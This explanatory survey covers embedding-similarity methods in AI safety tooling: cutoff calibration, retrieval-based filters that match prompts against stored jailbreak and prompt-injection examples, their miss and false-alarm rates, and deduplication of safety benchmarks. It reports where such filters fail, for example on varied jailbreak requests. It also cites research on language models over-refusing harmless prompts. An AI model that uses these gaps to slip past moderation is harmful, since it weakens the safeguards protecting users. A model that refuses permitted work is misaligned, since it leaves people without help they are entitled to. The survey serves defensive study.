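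*HypRAG* measured the effect by running 6,980 search queries on 100,000 passages, with each query returning ten. That gives 69,800 results in total, so at least 30% of the passages were bound to be left out. With one pooling method, 97.45% were never returned, and the remaining 2,550 appeared 27 times each on average. A different pooling method spread the results much more evenly, so the severity depends on the encoder's design as well as on the number of dimensions.

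A hub among a safety tool's stored examples could match many unrelated prompts. Raising the cutoff for the whole library would reduce these false alarms but also lose genuine matches with other examples. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) lists more than ten corrections for hubs, including several that adjust a score for how close each text is to the texts around it. Tacheny describes a related approach in semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. One such cache learns a separate cutoff for every stored question. An attacker can also create a hub on purpose, as a later section explains.

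Even without hubs, a fixed nearest-neighbour cutoff is more likely to produce a false match as the library grows. Suppose a harmless prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching any given stored example, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false match is then about 10% with 1,000 examples and 63% with 10,000.

### How many dimensions one cutoff needs

No cutoff works if no arrangement of the vectors gives the right matches. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and four documents lie around a circle in the order A, B, C, D. The two documents closest to a query are always next to each other on the circle, so no query can return A and C without also returning B or D.

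Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that this kind of limit exists for any fixed number of dimensions. They write the correct answers as a table with one row per query and one column per document, using 1 for a relevant pair and 0 for an irrelevant one. A single global cutoff works if all relevant pairs score above it and all irrelevant pairs score below it. An encoder with d dimensions can only produce score tables of rank d or less, where rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others.

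The rank needed for a global cutoff is either the "sign rank" of the answer table or one less. Sign rank is the lowest rank of any table with positive numbers for the relevant pairs and negative numbers for the irrelevant ones. Allowing a different cutoff for each query reduces the number of dimensions needed by at most one. This result applies to ideal vectors, but separate cutoffs can still help with real encoders, whose scores are higher around some texts than others.

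Sign rank turns out to be a weak limit. If each query has at most k relevant documents, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for a collection of any size, so five are enough for every possible pair of documents. But the scores on either side of the cutoff may then differ by less than a computer can represent. Weller and colleagues therefore added a margin m, the minimum distance of every score from the cutoff. For n documents and all possible groups of k, the number of dimensions d must satisfy:

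d ≥ log(number of groups of k among n documents) / log(1 + 1/m)

For all groups of ten among a million documents, with a margin of 0.1, this bound requires at least 52 dimensions. Current encoders have about 1,000 to 4,000, so the bound alone doesn't rule them out.

#### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues also built a test set called LIMIT to test how well real encoders handle many combinations of correct answers. It contains 50,000 short descriptions of invented people, each listing fewer than 50 things the person likes. The 1,000 queries have the form "Who likes apples?", and each has exactly two correct answers. All the correct answers come from the same 46 people, who form 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. A smaller version contains only those 46 descriptions.

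The table shows the share of correct answers each system found in its first 100 results on the full set and in its first two results on the small set.

| System | Full set, first 100 | Small set, first 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| Gemini Embedding | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| ModernColBERT, which keeps many vectors per text | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25, a keyword search method | 93.6% | 97.8% |

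The three encoders at the top date from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 descriptions and all 1,000 questions together, answered every question correctly. Keyword search (BM25) did well because the queries repeat words from the descriptions. When Weller and colleagues replaced those words with synonyms in the small set, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for Qwen3.

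Too few dimensions can't be the whole explanation. Encoders scored higher when they used more of their dimensions, but when Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without an encoder, they found a perfect arrangement for the small set using only 12 dimensions. An encoder with 32 dimensions, trained on the test questions, found 98.4% of the correct answers in its first ten results. Training on similar questions about other things instead raised this figure to at most 2.8%. The vectors had enough dimensions, but the encoders had not learned to represent dozens of unrelated facts in a way that worked for new questions. A long prompt with one harmful request among many harmless details may pose a similar difficulty.

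#### Why low dimensions often suffice

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, set out to explain why encoders with about 1,000 dimensions can search billions of documents. They prove that, for n documents, a number of dimensions proportional to k × log n is enough to get close to the largest possible margin. Going from a million to a billion documents increases log n, and therefore the required number of dimensions, by only about half.

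Bangachev and colleagues also challenge an earlier experiment by Weller and colleagues, who had adjusted vectors directly to find the largest collection in which every pair of documents could be retrieved. The limit was 47 documents in 12 dimensions and 626 in 45, from which they projected a limit of about 4 million in 1,024 dimensions. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a loss that scores each query-document pair separately instead of comparing documents with one another. They needed close to the theoretical minimum of five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. The projected limits therefore reflect the training method more than the geometry.

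Small margins can still make a cutoff hard to set. If the encoder must handle every possible group of k relevant documents, the largest margin is about 1/(2√k). For groups of 100 it is 0.05, so some relevant and irrelevant pairs will have scores only about 0.1 apart. Real tasks need far fewer combinations and may allow wider margins. Bangachev and colleagues tested only freely adjustable vectors, so their results show what is possible, not what current encoders achieve.

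### Small shifts in the embeddings

Margins matter because embeddings change when developers update a model. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied this risk in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, using 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. They embedded the comments with two Qwen language models and trained a classifier that multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the total with a cutoff. Its AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 on the original embeddings but fell to 0.50, which is chance level, after the researchers added random noise of 0.028 per coordinate. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. An operator who monitored only confidence could easily miss the failure.

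Sahoo and colleagues simulated these shifts by adding noise, adding one fixed vector to every embedding, or applying a transformation similar to a rotation. They did not compare two versions of a real model, and they list the size of real shifts as an open question.

The simulated shifts were also larger than the paper states. Noise of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding itself, so it turns the embedding by about 31°, while the paper gives about 1°. For comparison, replacing a word with its antonym turned Sentence-BERT embeddings by 27° on average.

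Sahoo and colleagues also report an AUROC near 0.5 after adding the same vector to every embedding. This is hard to explain, because the shift should change all the classifier's totals by nearly the same amount and so barely affect their order. They also found toxic and harmless comments harder to separate in the model trained to follow instructions, but that model was also larger (4 billion parameters against 0.6 billion), so instruction training may not be the cause. The study is a good reason to retest a classifier after every update, but it doesn't show how often ordinary updates break one.

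A similarity gate can fail in a different way after a model update if it compares new prompts with vectors stored from the old model. If the update rotated the embeddings by 31°, for example, even an exact copy of a stored text would score only 0.86. A gate that embedded both texts with the new model would be unaffected by a pure rotation, because the cosines between new embeddings would stay the same.

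### What to recalibrate

Tacheny's remedy is to translate each encoder's cosines into human ratings. The simplest version fits two numbers, a and b, to 5,749 rated pairs:

calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × cosine + b))

For example, with a = 20 and b = −17, a cosine of 0.80 becomes 0.27 and a cosine of 0.90 becomes 0.73. After calibration, a cutoff of 0.8 gave similar results for all six encoders. People had rated between 79% and 86% of the accepted pairs at least 0.8. Calibration doesn't change the order of the pairs, so it can't correct a wrong order. It would not have fixed the drift guard in the Frias audit, whose scores for harmful and faithful rewrites overlapped.

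The calibration did not transfer fully to two other collections, whose raters had followed different instructions. The encoders still agreed with one another better than before, but their calibrated scores were too low. For three of the six, the calibrated scores were further from the human ratings than the raw cosines. A safety team therefore needs pairs labelled for the relation that its own tool has to detect, and has to revisit the calibration when any of these things change:

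- A new encoder requires a new cutoff and new embeddings for every stored text. The same applies to a new version of the old encoder, or a change in its pooling method or instruction.
- A new domain requires labelled pairs from that domain, because its vocabulary and the usual similarity between unrelated texts may differ. Comparing random pairs from the old and new domains can reveal a shift before anyone labels them, but finding no shift does not prove that the cutoff still works.
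- A new language requires separate checks for pairs within that language and pairs that cross languages. Tacheny tested only English, and the encoders in Frank and Afli's test lost more accuracy when the rewrites included translations.
- A change in text length requires pairs of the new length, including short texts paired with long ones if the tool compares prompts with documents. All but 15 of the 2,758 texts in Tacheny's main test were single sentences, so a cutoff based on them is untested for full pages.

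## Moderating prompts by comparing them with known examples

A similarity filter compares each new prompt with examples that people have already judged harmful, and treats the prompt as harmful if it is close enough to the nearest ones. *Safe-Embed* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) names Rebuff and Vigil as ready-made tools of this kind. Such a filter can cover a new harm as soon as someone adds examples of it. But it misses harmful prompts that don't resemble any of its examples, and it can wrongly flag harmless prompts that do.

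### From stored examples to a decision

The filter works in four steps:

1. The operator collects labelled prompts, and an encoder computes an embedding for each.
2. The same encoder embeds the incoming prompt.
3. A nearest-neighbour search finds the stored prompts closest to it.
4. The software either applies a fixed rule to the neighbours or passes them to a classifier, which makes the decision.

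The simplest rule sets a cutoff on the highest cosine similarity between the new prompt and any stored one. Buonocore and Parimbelli (2025) describe other rules in *RAR*. Their method, retrieval-augmented rejection, is meant for chatbots that already search a collection of documents before answering. The operator adds decoy documents that describe harmful aims and marks them so the software can recognise them. A count rule might block a question if at least two of the five documents nearest to it are decoys, while a rank rule might block it if any of the nearest three is a decoy. If only the second-nearest of the five is a decoy, the rank rule blocks the question but the count rule does not.

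Meta's Class-RAG passes the known examples most similar to a prompt to a classifier. Chen and colleagues built it from an encoder, a library, a search module and a version of Meta's Llama 3 language model that they trained to classify prompts. Each library entry holds a prompt, its label, its embedding and a short explanation of the label. For every new prompt, the search module finds the two nearest safe entries and the two nearest unsafe ones. The classifier takes all four alongside the new prompt and outputs a probability that the prompt is unsafe. It can therefore allow a prompt that a similarity cutoff would block for being very close to an unsafe example.

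### Covering a new harm without retraining

The main advantage of a library is that it can be updated quickly. Chen and colleagues report that a change to the Class-RAG library takes effect within minutes to hours, while retraining a model typically takes days to weeks. To test whether the classifier follows the library, they swapped all the safe and unsafe labels and removed the explanations. The classifier then changed its answer on 99.5% of the prompts it had correctly called safe, but on only 12.3% of those it had correctly called unsafe. They attribute the difference to Llama 3's own safety training. New unsafe examples should therefore work well for blocking prompts, but new safe examples may do much less to prevent false alarms.

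*Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method that TikTok uses for videos. The system compares newly published videos with "seed" videos from a harmful trend. Moderators choose some seeds by hand. Software chooses others from dense clusters of trending videos, or keeps earlier seeds whose matches were mostly correct. Different similarity cutoffs trigger different actions, such as sending a video to reviewers or restricting it. The system also tracks how many of its top matches are correct and adjusts the seeds and cutoffs accordingly. It can handle a new trend within one day, while retraining a classifier takes five days on average.

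Liang and colleagues tested the system on 25 new trends, using 5% of each trend's videos as seeds, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real cases, and recall is the true positive rate. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores the share of real cases in the test set. The system scored 0.96, and the type of classifier TikTok uses scored 0.35. On three live trends, the system found at least 95.8% of the videos, while the classifier found at most 2.1%.

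However, the retrieval system had 5% of the examples of each of these trends, while the classifier had seen none, so the comparison mostly shows the value of having examples. A small classifier trained on the same examples would have been a fairer comparison.

The speed also depends on long training beforehand. Liang and colleagues trained their encoder for 20 days on 430 million videos, 230 million of which had detailed labels. The training treated videos with the same risk label as similar, and videos that looked alike but had different labels as different. On four moderation tasks, between 69% and 89% of the encoder's top 200 matches were correct, 4 to 12 percentage points more than with the best method that ignored the labels. An operator who uses an off-the-shelf, general-purpose encoder does not get this advantage.

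### How much depends on coverage

Class-RAG performed poorly on an outside dataset until relevant examples were added to its library. Chen and colleagues trained the classifier and built its original library of 7,050 examples from one collection of prompts for image generators. They then tested it on I2P++, which combines harmful image prompts from another source with harmless photo captions. The area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.229. After they added 1,691 examples to the library from I2P++ and a second outside dataset, none of them test prompts, the area rose to 0.791 without retraining.

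On the second dataset, which resembled the training data more closely, the score rose from 0.917 before the addition to 0.985 after it. The original library was therefore nearly useless for unfamiliar prompts, though it handled familiar ones adequately.

The relevance of the examples mattered more than their number. Chen and colleagues also averaged the I2P++ score over the original test prompts and eight versions with altered spelling or spacing. The average was 0.235 with the original library alone, 0.501 after they added 212 outside examples, and 0.677 with all 1,691, so the first 212 produced 60% of the gain. With no examples, the classifier averaged 0.303, more than with four neighbours from the original library, which suggests that irrelevant examples can be worse than none.

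Even the improved score may somewhat overstate how well the classifier would work in real use. All the harmless prompts in I2P++ are photo captions, so a library that contains some of these captions can help the classifier recognise the others by their style. Real users' harmless prompts take many more forms.

Buonocore and Parimbelli tested their decoys under similarly favourable conditions, because a language model without safety restrictions had written a decoy for each of the 98 subtopics in the test. The filter blocked 88.8% of the unsafe questions, compared with 69.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 51.5% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content. But it also blocked 27% of the safe questions, compared with 6.7% for Claude and 2.2% for Llama Guard. Buonocore and Parimbelli name coverage as a key limitation, and the test didn't measure how the filter would handle a subtopic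 without a decoy.

### Templated and varied attacks

*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko et al., 2026) tested a much larger library of 13,811 English prompts. Most were jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training, or prompt injections, which try to override its instructions. The filter used a multilingual encoder, so it could compare a Russian, Chinese or Arabic prompt directly with the English examples. It flagged a prompt if its highest cosine similarity to any example passed a cutoff. The table shows the results for the main encoder on four test sets. The last two columns give the share of harmful prompts caught when the filter flags about 1% of harmless ones.

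| Test set | AUROC, English | Caught, English | Caught, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the library | 0.829 | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| Templated prompt injections | 0.993 | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench, varied harmful requests | 0.618 or 0.719 | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0, a broad mix of unsafe content | 0.615 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

The paper gives two different AUROC values for JailbreakBench, but the contrast between the second and fourth rows is clear either way. Attacks that follow a familiar template lie close to the stored ones, even after translation, but varied requests don't. None of the three encoders in the study caught more than 7.3% of the varied requests on the Aegis set.

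Translation made much less difference than the type of attack. This is good evidence that an English library can protect users of other languages against the kinds of attack it already contains.

Coverage alone is not enough. The prompts in the first row came from the same source as the library, yet the filter caught only a quarter of them. Keeping false alarms near 1% required a cutoff of 0.79, compared with 0.60 for the templated set, so the harmless prompts from that source evidently also lie close to the stored attacks.

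Alanova and colleagues also propose a single cutoff of 0.66 for all languages, meant to keep false alarms near 1%, but the results in their appendix suggest the rate would be higher. On the first test set, even a stricter cutoff of 0.725 flagged 28.4% of harmless English prompts.

The same caution applies to the paper's most impressive result. On the first test set, the filter prevented 96.2% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against three language models. In one of these runs, only eight of 500 harmful prompts got past the filter. The filter must have used a far looser cutoff than the one that catches a quarter of the harmful prompts, so it would also have blocked many harmless ones.

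A larger library doesn't remove this trade-off. With a loose cutoff and a quarter of the stored prompts, the filter caught 94.8% of harmful English prompts in the first test set and flagged 63.2% of harmless ones. Using the full library raised the true positive rate to 98.1%, but it raised the false positive rate much more, to 80.1%.

### False alarms when harmful prompts are rare

A false positive rate of 1% sounds low, but harmful prompts are usually a small share of traffic. Suppose a service receives one million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful. The filter then wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000, or 9,990 prompts. The number of harmful prompts it finds depends on the kind of attack:

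| Share of harmful prompts caught | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3%, as on the Aegis set | 33 | 9,990 | 0.3% |
| 91.9%, as on the templated set | 919 | 9,990 | 8.4% |

A reviewer would have to read about 300 flagged prompts to find a harmful one in the first case, and about 12 in the second. For half of the flagged prompts in the second case to be harmful, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

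At this scale, the decoy filter would block 888 of the 1,000 harmful prompts but also about 270,000 harmless ones, so only 0.3% of the prompts it blocked would be harmful. Buonocore and Parimbelli chose a strict setting and point out that operators can relax it.

Harm can also be more common than one prompt in a thousand. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), human annotators judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts on the social network Bluesky to be unsafe. If 2.7% of the million prompts were harmful, the filter that catches 91.9% would flag about 24,800 of them along with 9,730 harmless ones, so 72% of the prompts it flagged would be harmful.

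An operator can send the flagged prompts to a slower check, such as a language model acting as judge, instead of blocking them. The slower check then runs on only about 1% of the traffic, but it can't catch the harmful prompts that the filter missed, which are 967 out of 1,000 in the first row of the table.

### Same topic, different intent

Many false alarms come from harmless requests on the same topic as a harmful one. Kim and colleagues studied such requests using 250 pairs of short English prompts. In one pair, the user asks for the best way to steal a car, first in the video game GTA 4 and then in real life. The two prompts share a topic and nearly all their words, but only the second is a request for help with a crime.

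Because encoders differ in how high they score unrelated texts, Kim and colleagues adjusted each cosine by the encoder's average for random pairs of prompts:

adjusted similarity = (cosine − average) / (1 − average)

A random pair scores about 0 on this scale and an identical pair scores 1. A cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.64 for an encoder whose random pairs average 0.721, and 0.89 for one whose random pairs average 0.092.

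Pairs that differ in context, such as the car example, averaged 0.59 across 11 encoders. Pairs about history, which contrast a request for facts with a request to justify an atrocity or a war, averaged 0.64. The encoders did better on pairs in which a violent word was literal in one prompt and figurative in the other, which averaged 0.36. This fits how encoders learn, since a figurative use usually changes the topic, while a fictional setting leaves it mostly unchanged.

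These scores don't give an error rate, because a filter could still work if harmful prompts with the same aim scored even higher. They probably don't when the wording differs. Kim and colleagues compare asking how to bully someone with asking for a sarcastic comment that will hurt someone's feelings. The two requests have a similar purpose but few words in common. A cutoff low enough to match them might well match the car-theft pair too.

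How much one example covers also depends on the category of harm. In a second test, Kim and colleagues took 939 unsafe prompts and checked how many of each prompt's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same category. The share was highest for requests for private information and for stereotypes, and lowest for disinformation, where the prompts ranged from false rumours about 5G networks to posting the same comment on thousands of websites. A few stored examples will therefore cover the first two categories much better than disinformation.

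In the Bluesky study, Majumdar and colleagues took 1,000 posts that the platform had labelled as harmful and found the nearest unlabelled post to each among 40 million others. Annotators judged 34.6% of these neighbours unsafe, almost 13 times the rate among random posts. Closeness to a harmful post was a strong sign that a post was unsafe, and the search found harmful posts that the platform had missed. But a filter that removed all 1,000 neighbours would have been wrong about roughly two thirds of them. The unsafe share would have been higher if the search had included posts that Bluesky had already labelled.

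Language models have a similar problem when they refuse harmless requests. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of three models to separate malicious prompts from ordinary harmless ones. The classifiers did this well, but they classified most harmless prompts of the kind that models wrongly refuse as malicious. Those prompts also had higher cosine similarity to malicious prompts than ordinary harmless prompts did.

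This result is only indirect evidence about filters because it comes from the internal vectors of chat models, not embeddings from an encoder trained for similarity. It does show that a classifier can separate harmful from ordinary prompts almost perfectly and still fail on look-alikes missing from its training data.

### Training a classifier on the embeddings

A cutoff on cosine gives every part of the embedding the same importance, including the parts that reflect topic. A trained classifier can learn which parts matter. Logistic regression, one of the simplest, has the same form as Tacheny's calibration formula, but with a learned weight w for each number in the embedding x:

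probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

The vectors (1, 3) and (−1, 3) from the first section have a cosine of 0.8. If the first number reflects intent and the second reflects topic, a classifier with weights of (2, 0) and b = 0 gives the first text a probability of 0.88 and the second 0.12. Even when an embedding mixes intent and topic, a classifier trained on suitable examples can learn a combination of numbers that separates them.

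*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) compares seven classifiers on the same embeddings. One, a nearest-neighbour vote, scores a prompt by the share of harmful examples among its five nearest neighbours. The table compares this vote with logistic regression and with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

| Method | Harmful prompts caught | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
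| Nearest-neighbour vote | 86.0% | 96.3% | 0.969 |
| Logistic regression | 94.7% | 93.6% | 0.984 |
| Gradient boosting | 95.9% | 95.2% | 0.990 |

The vote caught fewer harmful prompts than the trained classifiers but had the highest precision, so part of the gap exists because the vote was stricter at the chosen cutoff. The trained classifiers' advantage is smaller in AUROC but still clear. Their advantage may be larger over a plain cutoff on distance to harmful examples, because that method, unlike the vote, doesn't use harmless examples.

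The extra accuracy requires almost no extra time. Computing the embedding took about 35 milliseconds, and logistic regression or the fastest boosting method added less than 3. Ahmed and colleagues report 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of Meta's safety model.

The test probably inflates all the scores, because every harmless prompt came from a single collection and the harmful ones came from others. A classifier can do well by learning to recognise the collection. Even so, logistic regression flagged 5.4% of the harmless prompts. At these rates, if 1,000 of a million prompts were harmful, it would catch 947 of them and raise about 54,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real.

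The default cutoff of 0.25 also failed on one type of attack, which hides a harmful request in a harmless frame. Gradient boosting caught none of 60 such prompts at that cutoff but all of them at 0.03. Ahmed and colleagues report no false alarms at 0.03, which is hard to reconcile with their main results, where the same classifier already made some at 0.25.

A filter based on embedding similarity can be more robust than a trained classifier. In *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi compared two filters that keep off-topic questions away from a Japanese chatbot about export controls. One was a linear classifier trained on 86 relevant and 86 irrelevant questions. The other measured the cosine similarity between a question's embedding and the average embedding of the relevant questions. They then put export-control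 terms in front of irrelevant questions. With the largest encoder and five added terms, the similarity filter refused all 336 questions in the main test, while the classifier refused 51%.

Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the distance filter is more robust, but on that test this is true for only one of their five encoders. With the other four, the classifier refused more of the altered questions than the distance filter did. With one of those encoders, the classifier refused 68% and the distance filter 9%. Rzepka and colleagues also don't report how many relevant questions each filter refused, so the perfect score may be partly due to an overly strict cutoff.

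The choice between a classifier and a library also depends on how new the harm is. Adding a single example hardly changes the weights of a classifier trained on 26,000 prompts, but adding it to a library can catch close variants immediately. Once there are enough examples, refitting a small classifier on stored embeddings is quick, so the delay of days or weeks applies mainly to retraining large models. It makes sense to use a classifier for established harms and a library for new ones.

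Class-RAG combines the two, but it works because Chen and colleagues trained its classifier to use the neighbours. Majumdar and colleagues gave past moderation decisions to general-purpose models without such training. When given the posts nearest to the one under review, the models flagged too much and so did worse than with typical posts for each label. Even the typical posts brought no clear gain over the platform's written policy. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, the two approaches scored almost the same on a combined measure of precision and recall (0.59 and 0.60), and the examples cost 2.7 times as much to process. An operator using a general-purpose model as the classifier should therefore try a written policy before building a library of examples.

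## Removing duplicates from safety evaluations

The result of a safety evaluation is usually an average over test prompts, such as the share that a model refuses. Repeated prompts give some harms more weight in that average. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 prompts are near-copies of one request for a phishing email. A model that refuses all 20 and half of the other 80 scores 60%. With only one copy of the request, the model would score 41 out of 81, or 51%.

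Repeated prompts in a safety evaluation make the result look more precise than it is, because a model that refuses one copy will probably refuse the others too. Developers therefore use similarity scores to find and delete repeats. However, two prompts with a high similarity score may still test different behaviour, so deleting one can remove a distinct test.

### How much repeated items exaggerate precision

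The width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of independent items, so four times as many items halve it. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a correction from survey research called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (average group size − 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between scores within a group of related items. The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect. Suppose 200 items form 100 pairs. If a model always gets the same result on both members of a pair, ρ is 1, the design effect is 2, and the effective sample size is 100. If the results within pairs are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the effective sample size is 200.

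In *FUSE*, a framework for measuring dangerous capabilities, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked 200 biology and chemistry questions for repeats. Of these, 66 came from a collection of questions on laboratory protocols and fell into 28 groups, the largest with 12 members. The other 134 had no near-copies, which leaves 162 distinct questions. Jin and colleagues calculate that an interval computed as if all 200 questions were independent is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11. An interval of ±5.0 points should then be about ±5.6.

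That factor applies to an average that counts each group once. In an ordinary average, the group of 12 counts 12 times, and the uncertainty depends on the squares of the group sizes, which add up to 486 here. If a model got the same result on every question in a group, the interval would be too narrow by a factor of √(486/200), or 1.56, and the 200 questions would give about as much information as 82 independent ones. The factor for the ordinary average probably lies between 1 and 1.56, depending on how similar the model's results are on related questions.

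### Semantic deduplication step by step

The usual method for finding repeats by meaning was developed for training data. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, introduced it for web-scale collections, and NVIDIA lists the steps in its documentation:

1. An encoder computes an embedding for each item.
2. K-means sorts the embeddings into clusters.
3. The software computes the cosine similarity of every pair within each cluster.
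4. It treats pairs above a cutoff as duplicates.
5. It keeps one item from each group of duplicates and deletes the rest.

Clustering makes it practical to compare pairs in a large dataset. A million items form about 500 billion pairs, but if k-means divides them into 10,000 equal clusters, the software has to compare only the 49.5 million pairs within the same cluster. However, it misses any duplicates that fall into different clusters.

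The last step needs a rule for choosing which item to keep. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a deduplication method for training videos that keeps the highest-resolution copy and removes about 30% of the data. Test prompts have no obvious measure of quality, so the choice may depend on their order in the file.

*SemDeDup* reports that its method removed half of a subset of LAION, a large web dataset, with minimal loss of performance. This is good evidence for deleting similar items from training data, where the aim is for a model to learn just as well from what remains. Evaluations need a stricter standard, because a test that lacks a rare variant of a request can't detect a failure on it, even though a model may learn just as well without that variant.

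### Duplicates in AdvBench and HarmBench

AdvBench and HarmBench are widely used collections of harmful requests, and developers of later safety benchmarks have drawn on them. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared every pair of items within each collection. They counted an item as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other item reached a cutoff, and tried cutoffs from 0.7 to 0.99. For comparison, they ran the same check on samples of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

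At a similarity cutoff of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 items had a near-duplicate in the dataset, and at 0.99 more than 11% did. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench items were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the maths problems. HarmBench had much less repetition. At the same cutoff, 16% of its items were duplicated, compared with 3.5% of its maths sample.

Golchin and Wetter describe the method as a pairwise similarity check but don't specify whether the score is an embedding cosine or a measure of shared wording, so their percentages may not match what another tool would find at the same cutoffs. The comparison with maths problems is more informative because it applies the same check to both. It is an imperfect control, since stock phrases such as "step-by-step instructions" can make two requests similar even if they concern different harms. The results at 0.95 and 0.99 are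 better evidence of real repetition than those at 0.85.

At a similarity threshold of 0.85, AdvBench could have anywhere from 58 to 288 distinct items. The 11% of items with no duplicates account for 57 of these, and each group of duplicates adds one more. The other 463 items would form 231 groups if they came almost entirely in pairs, but only one group if a chain of similar items linked them all.

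### Choosing a cutoff

In *SafetyFlow*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) used language-model agents to build a safety benchmark from two million harmful prompts. Clustering so many prompts proved too difficult, so the system searched for similar prompts directly, using the Faiss toolkit and embeddings from a small Qwen3 encoder. The deduplication agent usually chose a similarity cutoff of 0.9, which left redundant prompts in the set, so Zhu and colleagues set it to 0.75.

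The finished benchmark has 23,446 prompts, about half the 46,534 that remained when the researchers skipped deduplication. The gap between the safety rates of the best and worst models was 27.6 points without deduplication and more than 30 points in the finished benchmark. The smaller benchmark therefore separates models better, but this doesn't show that each deleted prompt had an adequate substitute among those kept.

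In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) measured how the similarity cutoff affects duplicate detection. Their software splits sentences into single claims for fact-checking and removes repeated claims, using the BGE-large encoder and a cutoff of 0.92. Lowering the cutoff to 0.80 raised the share of claims flagged as duplicates by 10 to 11 percentage points. The extra matches included pairs like "X was born in 1921" and "X reigned from 1927", which are about the same person but state different facts. Raising the cutoff to 0.95 lowered the share by 2 to 3 points and missed real repeats, such as "X said Y" and "According to X, Y".

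Tran and colleagues consider a similarity cutoff of 0.92 the best compromise, but their examples suggest that no cutoff would separate real duplicates from pairs with different meanings. The real duplicates score about 0.93 to 0.95, but "John Smith chaired the committee" and "John Smith approved the resolution" can score about 0.94. Tran and colleagues report that false matches made up 0.1% of the 200 flagged pairs they checked by hand, which can't be right because one pair would be 0.5%.

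How strict a similarity threshold is also depends on the encoder. When Tran and colleagues replaced BGE-large with E5-base in their software, the share of outputs that passed all its checks fell from 90% to 45%, although the measured quality of the final claims stayed the same. SafetyFlow's threshold of 0.75 may therefore not be looser than 0.92, because the two systems use different encoders. The percentages for factual claims may not apply to safety prompts. But like those claims, prompts about one type of harm share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so the same kinds of error are likely.

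### Deleting items that test something different

Some evaluations test whether a model refuses too much by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them, such as the car-theft prompts from the previous section. The average similarity that Kim and colleagues found for such pairs corresponds to a cosine of about 0.89 for an encoder that scores unrelated prompts high, and about 0.63 for one that scores them low. For a pair with this average similarity, a cutoff of 0.75 would delete one of the prompts with the first encoder and keep both with the second.

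Deleting the harmless prompts can reverse the result of a test. Suppose an evaluation contains 100 harmful requests and a harmless counterpart for each. A model that refuses everything scores 50%. If the filter deletes the harmless counterparts, the same model scores 100%. If it deletes one prompt from each pair at random, both kinds remain but no longer cover the same topics, so a difference in refusal rates could come from the topics instead of the intent. The redundancy filter that Frias tested had a similar flaw, discarding documents that disagreed with the ones it kept.

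A filter can also remove variants that test different safeguards. A model that refuses a plain request in English may answer it in another language or as part of a role-play. Before deduplication, SafetyFlow creates such variants by rewriting prompts in the voices of different characters and translating them into eight languages, since models can be more vulnerable in languages with less training data. The table shows the final number of prompts with and without these two steps.

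| | Without deduplication | With deduplication |
|---|---|---|
| Without added variants | 37,386 | 21,368 |
| With added variants | 46,534 | 23,446 |

The variants added 9,148 prompts without deduplication but only 2,078 with it, so deduplication reduced the gain by about three quarters. Many of the removed variants may have been only rewordings. But multilingual encoders are meant to place a translation close to its original, so the filter probably also removed prompts that tested whether a safeguard works in another language.

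Developers can avoid some of these losses by comparing only items with the same expected behaviour, language and attack method. CuratorKIT, a library by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), takes a similar precaution with training data. When it checks for exact copies among examples of preferred and rejected answers, it compares the answers as well as the prompts, so it keeps examples that share a prompt but have different answers.

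### When matching the wording is enough

Jin and colleagues found the repeats in FUSE without an encoder. They broke each question into overlapping runs of eight characters and calculated lexical overlap from these runs instead of whole words. The 200 questions form only 19,900 pairs. At a cutoff of 0.80, this method found all 38 redundant questions they report. The highest score was 0.974, so a search for identical text would have found none of them.

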